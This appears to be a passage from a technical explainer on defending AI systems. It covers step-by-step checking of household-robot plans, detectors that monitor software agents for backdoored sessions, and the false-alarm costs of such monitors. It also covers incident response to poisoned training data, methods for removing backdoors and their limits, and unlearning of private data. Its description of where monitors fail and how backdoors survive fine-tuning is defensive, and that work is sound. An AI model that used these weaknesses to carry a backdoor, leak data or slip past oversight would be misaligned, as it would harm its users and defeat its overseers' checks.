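Some household robots write a plan as a list of steps, such as "grab the cup", before acting. A language model can check the list, but harm may come from a combination of steps that are far apart in it. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it.

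The method first removes objects that the plan doesn't involve from the description of the room. A language model then judges the plan one step at a time, using the earlier steps and the current state of each object. If it accepts a step, a second call to a language model updates the room's state, for example by recording that the cup now contains bleach. If it rejects a step, the robot stops.

To test the method, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 harmless plans from a household simulator and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones.

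The benefit of judging plans step by step depended on which model was the judge. Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral and Phi-4 missed between 21% and 49% of the harmful plans when they read the whole plan at once. Judging step by step substantially reduced their misses, even in the hardest cases. Three other models already did well on whole plans, and the method made them worse. With Grok-3-mini, the share of flagged plans that were harmful fell from 92.9% to 68.9%, and with GPT-OSS-120B it fell from 96.3% to 75.4%. The share of harmful plans they caught hardly changed. These judges flagged harmless steps such as walking towards a bin or throwing away clean towels. Harmful plans would be much rarer in a real home than in the test, so an even larger share of the alarms would be false.

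The researchers inserted the harmful steps themselves and did not test a planner with a backdoor. The judge also needs a written plan to read, and a vision-language-action model that turns images directly into movements does not produce one.

### Monitors for software agents

A monitor can check a software agent's tool calls for unusual patterns, but those patterns differ between language models, so the detectors Sanna tested failed on models they were not trained on. The November 2025 study covered six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 1,198 recorded sessions. Each detector used 51 measurements, such as the number of files read, the size of the outputs and the delays between steps.

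Timing varied most between models, which may partly reflect the different companies' servers. Training the detector on sessions from all six models raised its accuracy to 89.8%, and also telling it which model produced each session raised it to 90.6%, so most of the gain came from the wider training data. A company that changes its assistant's model should therefore collect new sessions and retrain the detector.

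Sanna also calculates the effect on staff if 1% of 10,000 daily sessions involved a backdoor. The detector would miss about 7 of those 100 sessions and flag about 703 harmless ones, so only about 12% of its alarms would be real. None of these figures covers backdoors learned in training.

The calculation takes less than a millisecond, but many of the measurements, such as total duration, describe a whole session, and by the time the session ends, the agent may already have sent the data. To prevent a leak, a monitor has to check each call before it runs, as one of the successful defences against SilentCall did.

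### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that is almost always right can still be unusable on a machine that makes many decisions. Suppose a monitor wrongly fires once in 10,000 decisions, and the robot makes five decisions a second:

5 × 3,600 = 18,000 decisions an hour

18,000 / 10,000 = 1.8 false stops an hour

That is about 14 false stops in an eight-hour shift. Limiting them to one in a 40-hour week would allow the monitor only one error in 720,000 decisions.

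Requiring two alarms in a row before stopping the arm would reduce false stops, but it would also delay every genuine stop by 0.2 seconds. If the errors were independent, two in a row would occur once in 100 million decisions, or about every 5,600 hours. In practice they would occur much more often, because successive camera images are nearly identical and whatever caused the first false alarm will often cause a second. A team could instead slow the arm at the first alarm and stop it at the second.

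Published rates may also be per run rather than per decision. A robot that completes 60 tasks an hour would have about five false stops an hour at the 8.57% rate measured for GoBA, and about one every three hours at the 0.57% rate for BadVLA.

### What to do after an alarm

If several vans fail to stop at stop signs with stickers on them and the company suspects its training data, it should first contain the system. It can replace the model with an earlier version, provided that version was not also trained on the bad clips. It should also pause automatic retraining, because recordings of the faulty driving could enter the next dataset. For an office agent, containment means blocking its tools and replacing any passwords it could read. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists corrupted memory as a separate cause of repeated unsafe behaviour, so a new model should not be given the old agent's stored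 notes until someone has checked them.

Next, the company preserves the exact model file, the dataset version, the training settings and the sensor recordings or tool logs from the incident as evidence, with a hash of each. Staff should not delete the bad clips right away, because investigators need them to search for similar records and to test the repair. The clips should go into restricted storage that no training job can read.

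Investigators can then trace the records. If the ledger shows that one contractor labelled the clips, they should check everything else from that contractor, along with near-copies from other sources. They should also test whether the sign fools a model trained without the suspect clips, since it might fool any model.

The company also has to find every model that the records could have affected. These include models fine-tuned from the faulty one and compressed copies installed in the vans. They also include models that were never trained on the original clips, such as a lidar detector trained on the faulty model's labels or a student agent trained to imitate a poisoned teacher model.

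### Choosing a repair

Retraining from scratch without the bad records is the most dependable repair, because the new model never learns from them. The tracing must be thorough, since the new model will still train on any bad records that investigators missed. Retraining also has to start from clean weights, and a company that bought its model may lack the data and computing power to retrain it.

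Further training on clean data takes fewer resources, but backdoors often survive it. BadNets showed in 2017 that a backdoor can partly survive retraining. Sanna cites a later result by Hubinger et al. that backdoors in language models can survive extensive fine-tuning. In the 2025 experiments described earlier, clean examples nearly erased one backdoor in Llama but barely affected those in Boisvert and colleagues' agents.

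Examples that contradict the payload work much faster. After an incident, the delivery company knows the trigger, so it can photograph stickered stop signs, label them correctly and add them to the training data. But fine-tuning has its own risks. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found that even harmless examples can weaken a chat model's safety training, and that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another.

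Targeted removal is meant to change only the faulty behaviour. In one such method, from *TMT*, the researchers recorded the backdoored robot model's actions without the trigger, then trained a copy to take the same actions whether or not the trigger was present. With the trigger present, success on the requested tasks rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5% for the three backdoors. Without the trigger, success changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

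The results are strong, though the paper calls them preliminary. The method can't produce the paired examples without the trigger, so a second, undiscovered backdoor could remain. The paper does not report whether the repair survives further fine-tuning.

Reese and colleagues consider removing a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance an unsolved problem. A repair can also harm a model that had no backdoor. In a TrojAI programme comparison on road-sign classifiers, pruning weights left such models with an accuracy of only 51%, while a method that corrects the model's activations as it runs left them at 98%. The second method needed 288 example classifiers, half of them with backdoors, to learn its corrections. It also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who uses the model file without the corrections still has the backdoor.

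### Checking that the repair worked

The TrojAI programme scored repairs by their fidelity, which combines the fall in the attack success rate (ASR) with the accuracy that remains:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

Suppose a repair lowers the success rate of the fleet's backdoor from 94% to 5%, and clean accuracy from 98.1% to 96.1%. Its fidelity is 0.947 × 0.980 ≈ 0.93. A second repair that removed the backdoor completely but lowered clean accuracy to 91% would also score 0.93. The company should therefore look at the backdoor's success rate and clean accuracy separately, because the first repair leaves vans that ignore 5% of stickered stop signs, while the second leads to many more ordinary mistakes.

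Someone who did not carry out the repair should run the tests, using triggered clips that were not used in the repair. If none of 500 triggered tests produces the payload, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 0.6%. The tests should include stickers of other colours and sizes, and other signs with the same sticker, in case the repair blocked only the exact trigger. The baseline is again the model trained without the suspect records.

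To check whether the repair lasts, the company can put a copy of the model through its next planned round of fine-tuning and repeat the tests. It should also repeat them after every later update and keep the run-time monitor on.

### Removing private data from a trained model

A privacy find needs a different response. If the office assistant reveals a customer's door code, investigators first have to establish whether the code came from the model's weights or from a mailbox or stored note the assistant could read. Either way, the quickest protection is to change the code. If the assistant reveals something nobody can change, such as a medical history, the company may have to take the model offline.

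Deleting a record from storage keeps it out of future training but does not change the weights of models already trained on it, including copies that customers have downloaded. Retraining without the record and its near-copies removes its influence completely.

A company that expects many deletion requests can reduce the computation needed for retraining. It could divide its million clips into 20 groups, train a model on each group and combine their predictions by vote. To delete one clip, it would then retrain only one model on 50,000 clips. This saves less computation as requests accumulate, since ten deletions spread at random would affect about eight of the groups. Each model also learns from far fewer examples, which could make the vans worse at recognising rare scenes.

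Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing weights to make the model perform worse on the deleted record, but it can easily go too far. In the earlier front-door example, models trained on the clip averaged a score of 4, and models that had never used it averaged 2, with a standard deviation of 1. If unlearning pushed the score down to −1, the clip would stand out as clearly as before, because models that never trained on it rarely score that low. Unlearning should aim for a score typical of those models, so an evaluator needs to train some of them for comparison.

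Deleting exposed records can expose others, so the company should also repeat the membership tests after a deletion, starting with the remaining clips most similar to the deleted ones.
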